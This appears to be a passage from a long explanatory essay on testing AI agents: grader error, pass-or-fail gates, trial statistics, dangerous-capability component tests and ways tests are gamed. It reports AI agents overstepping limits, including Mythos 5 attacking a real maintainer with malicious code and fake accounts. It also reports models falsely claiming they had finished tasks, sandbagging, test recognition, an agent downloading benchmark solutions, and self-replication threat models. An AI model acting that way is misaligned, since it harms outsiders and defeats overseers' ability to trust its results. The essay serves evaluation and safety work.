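The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose its policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and exchanges within 60 days. A customer wants a refund for headphones that arrived 40 days ago. The agent exchanges them, waits for the new pair to arrive, and then refunds the new pair. Each step follows the written policy, but a grader that expects no refund will record a failure. The shop has to decide whether an exchange restarts the 30-day period, write that into the policy, and then grade the agent against the new rule, because changing the grader won't settle whether the agent was right.

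Sometimes a grader contradicts clear instructions. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which the instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Models failed for following the instructions, while those that ignored the stated target did better.

### Estimating a grader's error rate

Developers can find many faults before they test an agent. A reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Several correct solutions that people wrote independently should also pass, which is a better check for tests that are too narrow than a single reference solution. Anthropic adds that if a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

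After a test, developers can estimate the remaining error by checking a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures by hand. Suppose the refund agent scores 80%, and the shop reviews 50 passes and 50 failures. It finds that 5 of the passes were wrong and 10 of the failures were correct. The estimated true success rate is then

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76%

If the shop had reviewed only the failures, it would have corrected the score in the wrong direction, to 84%.

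## When should a test be a pass-or-fail gate instead of part of a score?

Even with accurate graders, the shop has to decide how to combine their results. Examiners of trainee doctors face the same decision, because a trainee may know the textbooks well but communicate badly with patients.

Onishi et al. (2018) compare compensatory scoring, where strong parts of an exam can offset weak ones, with conjunctive scoring (they call it noncompensatory), where a candidate has to pass every part. If xᵢ is the score on part i, wᵢ is its weight and the weights add up to 1, the two rules are

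compensatory: pass if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ c

conjunctive: pass if x₁ ≥ c₁ and x₂ ≥ c₂ and … and xₘ ≥ cₘ

where c is the pass mark for the total and cᵢ is the minimum for part i.

An evaluation can combine the two rules. According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting*, examiners tend to favour partially compensatory standards, which set a pass mark for the total along with further minimums. Agent evaluations with gates usually work this way too, setting minimums for a few requirements and scoring the rest.

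### Two refund agents

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents. Agent A completes 92% of its tasks but makes an unauthorised refund in 3% of cases. Agent B completes 85% and makes no unauthorised refunds. The shop gives completion a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2, where safety is the share of cases without an unauthorised refund:

A: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.930

B: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.880

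Agent A wins by five points, yet a gate on unauthorised refunds would reject it.

With these weights, one extra completed task makes up for four unauthorised refunds, which is probably not what the shop intended. Agent B scores higher than agent A only when safety has more than 70% of the weight, but then an agent that refused every request would score at least 0.7.

The shop could instead score the agents in dollars. Suppose an unauthorised refund costs $60, and each task the agent fails to complete costs $5 in staff time. Over 10,000 cases, agent A's 700 extra completed tasks save $3,500, but its 300 unauthorised refunds cost $18,000, so agent B scores better without any gate. This works as long as the shop knows the cost and frequency of each mistake. Fraud makes both hard to predict, because people who find a way to get money from the agent will use it again and tell others.

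Agent A's failure rate is realistic for some current models. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), three open-weight models used a forbidden tool on 4.35% to 6.76% of legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

### What to put behind a gate

A requirement is a good candidate for a gate if breaking it does harm that other successes can't offset. Sending a refund to a stranger does this kind of harm, because the shop may never recover the money and the real customer still needs to be paid. Politeness can be part of the score instead, since an agent that is sometimes curt but resolves more cases may well be the better choice. Onishi et al. give patient safety as a reason to make doctors pass each part of an exam separately.

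The rule also has to be clear enough for two reviewers to agree on whether an agent broke it. "Get human approval for refunds above $100" is clear enough, but "don't mislead the customer" is too vague. When a vague rule covers a serious harm, the shop can write a narrower one to use as the gate, such as "never state a refund amount that differs from the payment record". The airline policy rules in which Cao found gaps would make bad gates, because agents would fail for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

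Finally, the gate needs a reliable grader, since no other result can make up for a wrong verdict. Some practical medical exams, in which candidates move through a series of short tasks called stations, have a "killer station" that every candidate must pass. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, consider this hard to defend because the result of a single station is too unreliable to decide the whole exam. For the same reason, the shop should base a gate on many trials and, where possible, have a program check the payment record.

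Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass, and a hybrid of the two. A hybrid would suit Anthropic's refund task. The identity check and the $100 limit could be gates, while empathy and clarity count towards a score.

### Gates on each attempt

Some benchmarks apply a gate to every attempt. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, tested web agents on 375 office tasks with 3,057 policy requirements, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Their measure, completion under policy, gives credit for a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any policy:

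completion under policy = (1/T) × Σ Cₜ × [Vₜ = 0]

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of violations during task t. The bracket equals 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise.

Three agents based on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without violating a policy. The rate of completion without violations fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. A small gap between the two rates doesn't necessarily mean that an agent follows policies reliably. WebVoyager's rates were close, at 12.8% and 10.3%, because, according to Levy and colleagues, it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply.

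*Beyond Task Completion* applied a stricter gate to successful runs on tau-bench. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer every question. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, used a narrower gate for agents that handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Each of the 73 tasks has safety rules from the aircraft's handbook, and an agent that breaks one fails the task even if it later corrects the mistake. The effect of the gate differed greatly:

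| Test | Agent | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench, retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Tau-bench, retail | Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Tau-bench, retail | Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| AeroCopilotBench | Average of 12 models | 39.7% | 39.0% |

On tau-bench, the gate moved Mistral's model from second place to last. In the cockpit evaluation, it made little difference because most unsafe runs also failed the task. Only 20 of the 2,628 runs completed the task but broke a safety rule.

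The tau-bench gate had a large effect partly because it covered much more than harmful actions. In the airline tasks, false statements about data or policy made up 55% of the violations in Mistral's successful runs. Some of these could cost a customer money, but others may be harmless, and the gate treats them all alike. The grader was a language model, and people who checked a random sample of 150 of its judgements confirmed 89%, so some rejected runs were probably sound.

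*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer benchmark from the software company Salesforce, relies more on programs. It tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. Each task has its own checks on the agent's actions, their order, its replies and the records it must leave alone, and the agent must pass all of them. In one run, the agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, but the run failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Overall success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. On the customer-support tasks, the average was 56% and the best system reached 68%.

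Benchmarks differ on whether to count forbidden actions that were blocked. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $250 without approval, but the payment tool rejects the request. Banerjee and colleagues count an attempt to use a forbidden tool as a violation even if the tool rejects it. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts only forbidden actions that took effect. The shop should record both counts, because actions that took effect show how well the agent and its safeguards together protect customers, while attempts show how much the shop depends on those safeguards.

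With a gate on each attempt, the shop would still have ranked agent A above agent B. Even if all of agent A's unauthorised refunds happened in tasks that counted as complete, its rate of clean completions would be 89%, against 85% for agent B. To keep agent A away from customers, the shop needs a separate limit on unauthorised refunds across all trials.

### Gates on a release

A release gate applies to the whole agent and determines whether the developers may ship it. Developers of advanced models also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and crossing a threshold can trigger extra safeguards before release.

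The most common release gate for ordinary products is the regression suite, a set of tasks that the agent already handles and should keep handling. Anthropic says such a suite should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Tests of new capabilities, by contrast, should start with a low pass rate so that developers have something to improve. When the agent passes a capability task almost every time, the task can move to the regression suite.

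In its online teaching material, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 real tasks and running them whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or tools. Every incident with real users becomes a new test. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's coding agent has a written instruction not to log full messages. A developer deletes that line to shorten the instructions, believing that an automatic check for fields marked as personal makes it unnecessary. The agent then logs a whole message, including a customer's name and phone number in an unmarked field. Four of the agent's five tests pass, including the check for marked fields, but the fifth finds the logged message and blocks the change.

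Some testing software builds the distinction between gates and scores into its results. In the agent framework described in Mastra's *Gates and verdicts*, a gate must average a perfect score across all test cases, while other measures can have lower thresholds. The verdict is "failed" if any gate fails, "scored" if all gates pass but another measure misses its threshold, and "passed" if everything succeeds.

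A large regression suite can block too many releases if it requires the agent to pass every task. If an agent passes each of 50 independent tasks 99% of the time, it passes all 50 only 61% of the time, so the suite would block four in ten releases of an agent that hasn't got worse. If the shop allows up to two failures, it blocks only 1.4% of these releases. It can allow two failures on ordinary tasks and still block any release that makes an unauthorised refund in testing.

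### How many clean trials are enough?

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

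| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that agent A gets through without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The shop needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact number as 299. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), an agent benchmark that measures damage, used the same rule to plan a few hundred runs for each condition expected to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%.

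If the shop tested agents A and B on 100 cases each, agent A's three unauthorised refunds would justify rejecting it. Agent B made none, but that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, the same rate that agent A showed. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance, so the shop should test agent B further before releasing it.

The bound also depends on which cases the trials cover. In 300 conversations with honest customers, the agent has few opportunities to pay a stranger, so a clean result is little evidence of how it handles fraud. The trials need to include people who try to get money they aren't owed. More generally, passing a gate is almost meaningless if no task gives the agent a reason to break the rule. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring a benchmark's coverage as the share of policy rules that at least a set number of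 tasks would require the agent to break.

Repeating a test case can provide less information than testing a new one. Suppose the shop writes 30 fraud attempts and runs each ten times. If the agent always responds to the same attempt in the same way, the 300 trials give only as much information as 30, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Even with varied cases, the bound holds only if the agent behaves in the test as it would with real customers.

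Published results often leave out what a reader needs to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or almost zero failures from AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither figure can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent trials. A reported 0% without the number of trials gives no bound.

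### When gates block a good agent

Each gate will sometimes fail an agent that meets the requirement, because of a grading error or a fault in the test environment. If k independent gates each do this with probability f, the chance that at least one blocks a sound agent is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 20 independent gates that each have a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per gate, or fewer gates.

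Adding gates can raise the overall failure rate, as it would have in the Japanese exam for family doctors that Onishi et al. studied. Between 4.4% and 7.6% of the 251 candidates failed each of its four parts. If candidates had to pass every part, 18.7% would fail the exam, compared with 4.8% if a weighted total decided the result. The 18.7% would have been about 23% if failures on the parts were independent, but weak candidates tended to fail more than one part.

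A higher failure rate alone doesn't show that the stricter rule is wrong, since some of the additional candidates who failed may have been unfit to practise. Onishi et al. also estimated reliability, which fell from 0.86 with the weighted total to 0.33 with four gates. The two figures come from different statistical methods, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Merging the two clinical skills parts, whose scores were closely related, raised the stricter rule's reliability to 0.50. The shop could likewise merge two gates that check almost the same thing.

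A gate that allows no failures can also reject an agent that is safe enough. Suppose the shop would accept a failure rate below 1%, and an agent's true rate is 0.1%. That agent has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the shop runs 475 trials and allows one failure, it gets about the same 1% bound and rejects this agent only 8% of the time. The shop should still investigate that one failure, because a fault that a fraudster can trigger on purpose is worse than a rare accident.

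Rerunning a failed gate until it passes defeats its purpose. An agent with a fault that makes it fail half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three runs. It is better to have a person read the transcript of the failed run. If the grader was wrong, the developers can correct it and regrade every trial; otherwise, the release stays blocked.

### Objections to gates

Critics can fairly call many thresholds arbitrary. Homer and Russell describe a medical exam that always requires candidates to pass 11 of 16 stations, although the stations may be harder in some years. They propose setting the number after each exam, based on its difficulty. This makes less sense for unauthorised refunds, because the shop's loss doesn't depend on how hard the test was. The shop can instead base the limit on the harm it is willing to accept. If it expects 2,000 fraud attempts a year and could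 accept ten successes, the limit is 0.5%, and showing that an agent meets it takes about 600 trials without an unauthorised refund. Choosing ten is still a judgement, as is choosing a safety weight of 0.2, but managers can discuss ten stolen refunds more easily than a weight.

Gates also discard information. *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges its gate treats all violations as equally serious, and suggests penalties that depend on the risk. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) uses a softer gate to train customer-support agents. Breaking a rule reduces the agent's reward, but the agent always keeps at least 40% of it. This can help an agent learn from a partly good answer. But if the softer gate were used to decide whether to release an agent, it would again let good results make up for forbidden ones. The shop can keep the strict gate for the release decision and also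 report the number, type and cost of violations, so that developers know what to fix.

Another problem is that an agent can pass many gates by doing nothing. For example, an agent that never issues refunds will pass a gate against unauthorised ones. A milder version of this problem is common in CRM-Agent-Bench. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. Almost three quarters of the failures involved no forbidden action.

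Some safety scores reward an agent for always being suspicious. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads transcripts and labels them safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. The score, F1, combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label and does not directly count safe transcripts labelled correctly. If a share π of the transcripts is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), and in R-Judge π is 52.7%.

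The remedy is to combine the gate with a minimum for useful work. AeroCopilotBench checks every task with a program that submits without doing anything, and accepts the task only if that program scores zero. The shop could require the agent to pass the fraud test and complete at least 80% of legitimate refunds. Agent B would meet that minimum, but an agent that refuses every refund would not.

The opposite mistake is to count a correctly blocked action as a failed task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench with security restrictions like those in many companies, such as limited internet access and no administrator rights. Under the strictest policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. But 7 of the 89 tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy forbids. The totals still included these tasks,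 which could account for up to 7.9 points of an agent's loss. In two other tasks, the graders rejected valid solutions that complied with the policy. On one of them, the success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6% after a repair.

Testers can avoid this by confirming that every task has a solution within the rules. If a customer asks the refund agent for $250, the agent should request human approval and pay nothing until someone approves. The grader should check for both, because an agent that ignored the customer would also leave the payment record unchanged.

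## How are component tests used to rule out dangerous capabilities?

When developers test whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, or copy itself onto other computers and escape human control, they hope it will fail. Running such an act in full is often dangerous or impractical, so they usually test its parts. If the model fails at a part the act requires, it probably can't perform the act.

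### The argument from inability

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangerous act requires the capabilities C₁ to Cₙ.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. The model therefore probably can't perform the act.

A useful agent needs every part to work, but one missing part is enough to rule out a dangerous act. Let P(Cᵢ) be the chance that the model manages part i in one attempt, and let u be the chance that it succeeds by a route that skips at least one of the listed parts. Every success either includes all the parts or skips one, so

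P(act) ≤ min[P(C₁), …, P(Cₙ)] + u

This bound holds even if the parts aren't independent, unlike the formula p^n. If a model succeeds at three parts 90% of the time and the fourth 2% of the time, its success rate on the whole act is at most 2% plus u.

An attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87%. Pass@k is therefore a better measure here than the average success rate. Testers also need many attempts to establish that a rate is low, since ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

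Developers can present this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for cyberattack risks. The developer first describes specific risks, such as a model that helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then tests the model on proxy tasks, chosen to stand in for the real activity.

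The developer has to defend each step of the argument, showing that the list of risks is complete and that the proxy tasks are representative. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to state the known ways the argument could fail. They start with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

*Safety Cases* (2024) adds stricter conditions. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, and this training must reliably bring out its abilities. The model must also remain incapable if users modify it after release. The testers must be about as good as users and the models themselves at thinking of harmful strategies.

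### Twenty parts of self-replication

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) applies the argument to autonomous replication, in which an AI agent makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. The researchers adapted fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Starting from replication, they identified four required capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copies running beyond human control. They broke these down further into 20 families of tasks that they could test separately.

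The best of the seven models tested had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. For a single task, a pass@10 of 50% means a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. The models did well at tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as using cloud-computing providers' websites, but worse at setting up copies of themselves that would keep running.

AISI concluded that no model could yet perform every part. It argued that a model that fails some parts probably can't replicate itself, but it did not claim that a model that passes all of them can. A model might pass all 20 separately and still fail to complete them in sequence, just as the customer-support agents improved at single turns but completed few workflows.

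The results are too old to show what current models can do, and AISI expected some to change quickly. One of the main obstacles was the identity check that financial companies run on new customers. AISI thought that better image generation, released after its tests, would substantially improve models' performance on this check.

### Routes that the list leaves out

A human accomplice could also get the model past the identity check. AISI concluded that the check would be a significant barrier for models without human help. The first premise therefore depends on its assumptions about who else takes part. Goemans and colleagues address this by defining each risk in terms of what a person can do with the model's help.

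The refund agent shows how easily testers can miss a route. Suppose its payment tool can send money only to the card that paid for the order, but the agent can also issue store credit to any email address. If nobody lists store credit as a route, the shop can test the payment tool thoroughly and still wrongly conclude that the agent can't give money to a stranger. In the formula, the minimum is then zero and u is the whole risk.

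The shop's argument rests on the agent's limited access, not on a lack of skill. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers models that might covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and warns that this kind of argument weakens as models become more autonomous. A highly autonomous model could obtain the missing access for itself.

Some routes are impossible to list in advance. Goemans and colleagues distinguish conventional cyberattacks, which experts can describe from past experience, from new kinds that AI might make possible. For the new kinds, they rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and evidence that the developer could respond in time. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't effectively withdraw it, so the original list has to be much more thorough.

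### Failures that do not show inability

The second premise needs evidence that the model can't do something, but a failed test shows only that it didn't. The model may have failed because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers didn't bring out what it can do. A weak harness can greatly lower a model's score, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. A company choosing a coding agent might reject a good product as a result, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the same mistake creates false reassurance. A small computing budget can also lower scores. Models on AISI's cyber ranges kept getting further when they could use more tokens.

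Models may also decline to do the task. In RepliBench, some took no action but reported that they had finished, and some skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. A grader records all of these as failures. Testers have to read the transcripts to distinguish refusal from inability, or use a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

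A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the test was about their conduct. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

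That experiment measured conduct, but the problem also affects tests of ability. A model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the argument. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and m the probability that the test misses it. If a model without the capability always fails, then

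P(capable | failed) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

| Probability before the test | Test misses 10% of capable models | Test misses 50% of capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |

If a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous capability before testing, failing a good test is strong evidence that it doesn't. In the bottom row, the capability was already likely before testing, perhaps because earlier models had almost passed. In that case, even after the model fails the good test, it is still very uncertain whether it has the capability.

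### Why the evidence expires

Component tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability once a model passes all of them, and this can happen quickly. In a risk report on its model Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection. Small gains in reliability can undo this kind of reassurance because they compound over a long task.

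By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined that decision in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its harness and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

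Five of the 16 first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, although one never answered the question directly. METR noted that following up only with these five could bias the result towards low risk. METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

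METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, largely because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

By August, Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It was writing about an unreleased model, "Model 2", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

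### From test results to thresholds

AI companies use capability thresholds to link such evidence to decisions. A threshold is a level of ability at which a company's own rules require extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels" and uses early-warning tests to alert the company before a model reaches one.

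An early warning has to allow for progress between tests. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it scores 60% on a test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. An alert at 60% could come almost four months late, so the company should set it at 40%. If scores rise twice as fast, the company has to lower the alert to 20%, or keep it at 40% and test every two months.

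The rules also have to cover uncertain results. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic has gone further and acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that covers both observed and expected speed-ups. In an amended stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

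Five days earlier, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A threshold that includes forecasts lets a company act when its tests no longer separate one model from the next. But it is harder for outsiders to check a forecast based on the company's internal data than to rerun a test.

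### What a realistic test can cost

Once a model passes the component tests, testers can learn more by having it attempt the whole task in a realistic setting. AISI named end-to-end tests as a next step after RepliBench, and its cyber ranges already cover complete attacks. In July 2026, one of these evaluations led to attempts against real people.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two ranges, with 122 runs by seven models. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

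In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. But AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

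The agents' internet access was intentional, so they had not escaped from their test environment. Faults in the task contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents overstepped the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as intended, needed such an instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. A general security alert exposed the activity on July 28, three days after it began.

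Anthropic had similar incidents in its own cyber tests. Its staff told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access. It is also adding extra checks that each task has a permitted solution, and live monitoring that can block actions. These measures make realistic tests slower and more expensive, and restricting the network can make them less realistic. Component tests in a closed environment avoid most of the danger, but they can't replace a test of the whole act.

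### Arguments from safeguards and behaviour

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely at first on inability, the argument that a model can't do harm, and would need other arguments as models crossed dangerous thresholds. They could argue for control, meaning that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or for trustworthiness, meaning that the model could do harm but reliably doesn't.

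Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what its models can do. In the August 2026 risk report, only the first of the eight main claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is about limited capability. Most of the others are about how likely harmful aims are and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

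Outside reviewers were not convinced that these other claims were enough to support the conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the models' limited capabilities are still the main reason to conclude that the risk is low, although Anthropic's tests have become much less able to demonstrate those limits.

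In the simulated security challenges, good behaviour can be hard to distinguish from inability. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore warn that models stopped mainly by obstacles could attack more often where an attack is easier.

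Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, they added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked, the model increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

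Evidence about a model's behaviour also has to be collected after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment remains necessary but can't be the main safeguard, partly because Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only during later internal use. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorisation regularly. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than testing one model at its public release. They can also cover models like Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release.

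## How can each kind of test be gamed?

An agent can game a test during a run, for instance by copying an answer it finds on the test computer. A developer can game it before the run, by building answers into the harness, or afterwards, by publishing only the best of several results.

The Terminal-Bench team penalizes cheating by agents and cheating by developers differently. If the agent exploited a loophole, such as by using a solution posted on the internet, that trial scores zero. If the developer altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about particular tasks, the team takes down the whole submission. Some cases involve both the agent and its developers. For example, the ForgeCode agent downloaded solutions during a step that its developers had added, and saved them in a file of notes that it writes at the start of a run. The team applied the milder penalty in that case.

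### Component scores that don't help the whole agent

Suppose the shop's policy handbook has 200 passages and a refund decision needs three of them. If the shop measures its search only by recall, a developer can reach 100% by making the search return the whole handbook. Precision falls to 1.5%, and the model has to find the three relevant passages among 200. If the shop measures only precision, the developer can make the search return one passage that is almost certainly relevant and leave out the rule about human approval. Measuring both prevents these two tricks.

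An average score can hide a neglected part of the agent's work, as it did in the Dialpad study of support agents, where most turns were written replies. A developer could raise such an average by training the model only on replies, without making the agent any better at issuing refunds.

Developers can also fit a component to its test cases without meaning to. Suppose they try 20 wordings of the refund prompt on the same 100 cases, and every wording has a true accuracy of 90%. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95% by luck. To measure accuracy without this bias, the developers need a second set of cases that they use only on the final version. If they keep using the second set to choose between versions, its scores will become inflated too.

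### Passing a gate without being safer

The shop requires the agent to complete 80% of legitimate refunds, which rules out an agent that refuses everyone. A developer can still meet this requirement by making the agent refuse the fifth of legitimate customers who look most suspicious, such as people returning a gift or writing from a new email address. The shop can prevent this by setting a minimum for each kind of legitimate request.

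Developers can also get past a threshold by luck. An agent that completes 78% of legitimate refunds has about a 36% chance of completing at least 80 refunds in a test of 100. If the developers submit three equally good versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%.

Safety gates have the same weakness. Agent A, which makes an unauthorised refund in 3% of cases, has a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without making one. If its developers submit 20 new versions that are no safer, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The shop should therefore record every submission and require more trials. To keep the overall chance at 5% across 20 submissions, it has to limit each version's chance of passing to 0.25%, which takes 197 clean trials instead of about 100. It should also write new fraud attempts each time, because developers who have seen the old ones can block exactly those.

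Retries within a run cause a similar problem if the agent can resubmit until the grader accepts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) notes that more attempts can't lower an imperfect grader's rate of false passes. If s is the agent's true success rate per attempt, f the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and g the share of wrong ones it accepts, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

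s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. The refund grader from the earlier example rejects 10% of correct refunds and accepts 20% of wrong ones, so an agent with a true success rate of 10% passes 27% of tasks on the first attempt. With ten independent attempts, it passes 96%, but only a third of the accepted refunds are correct.

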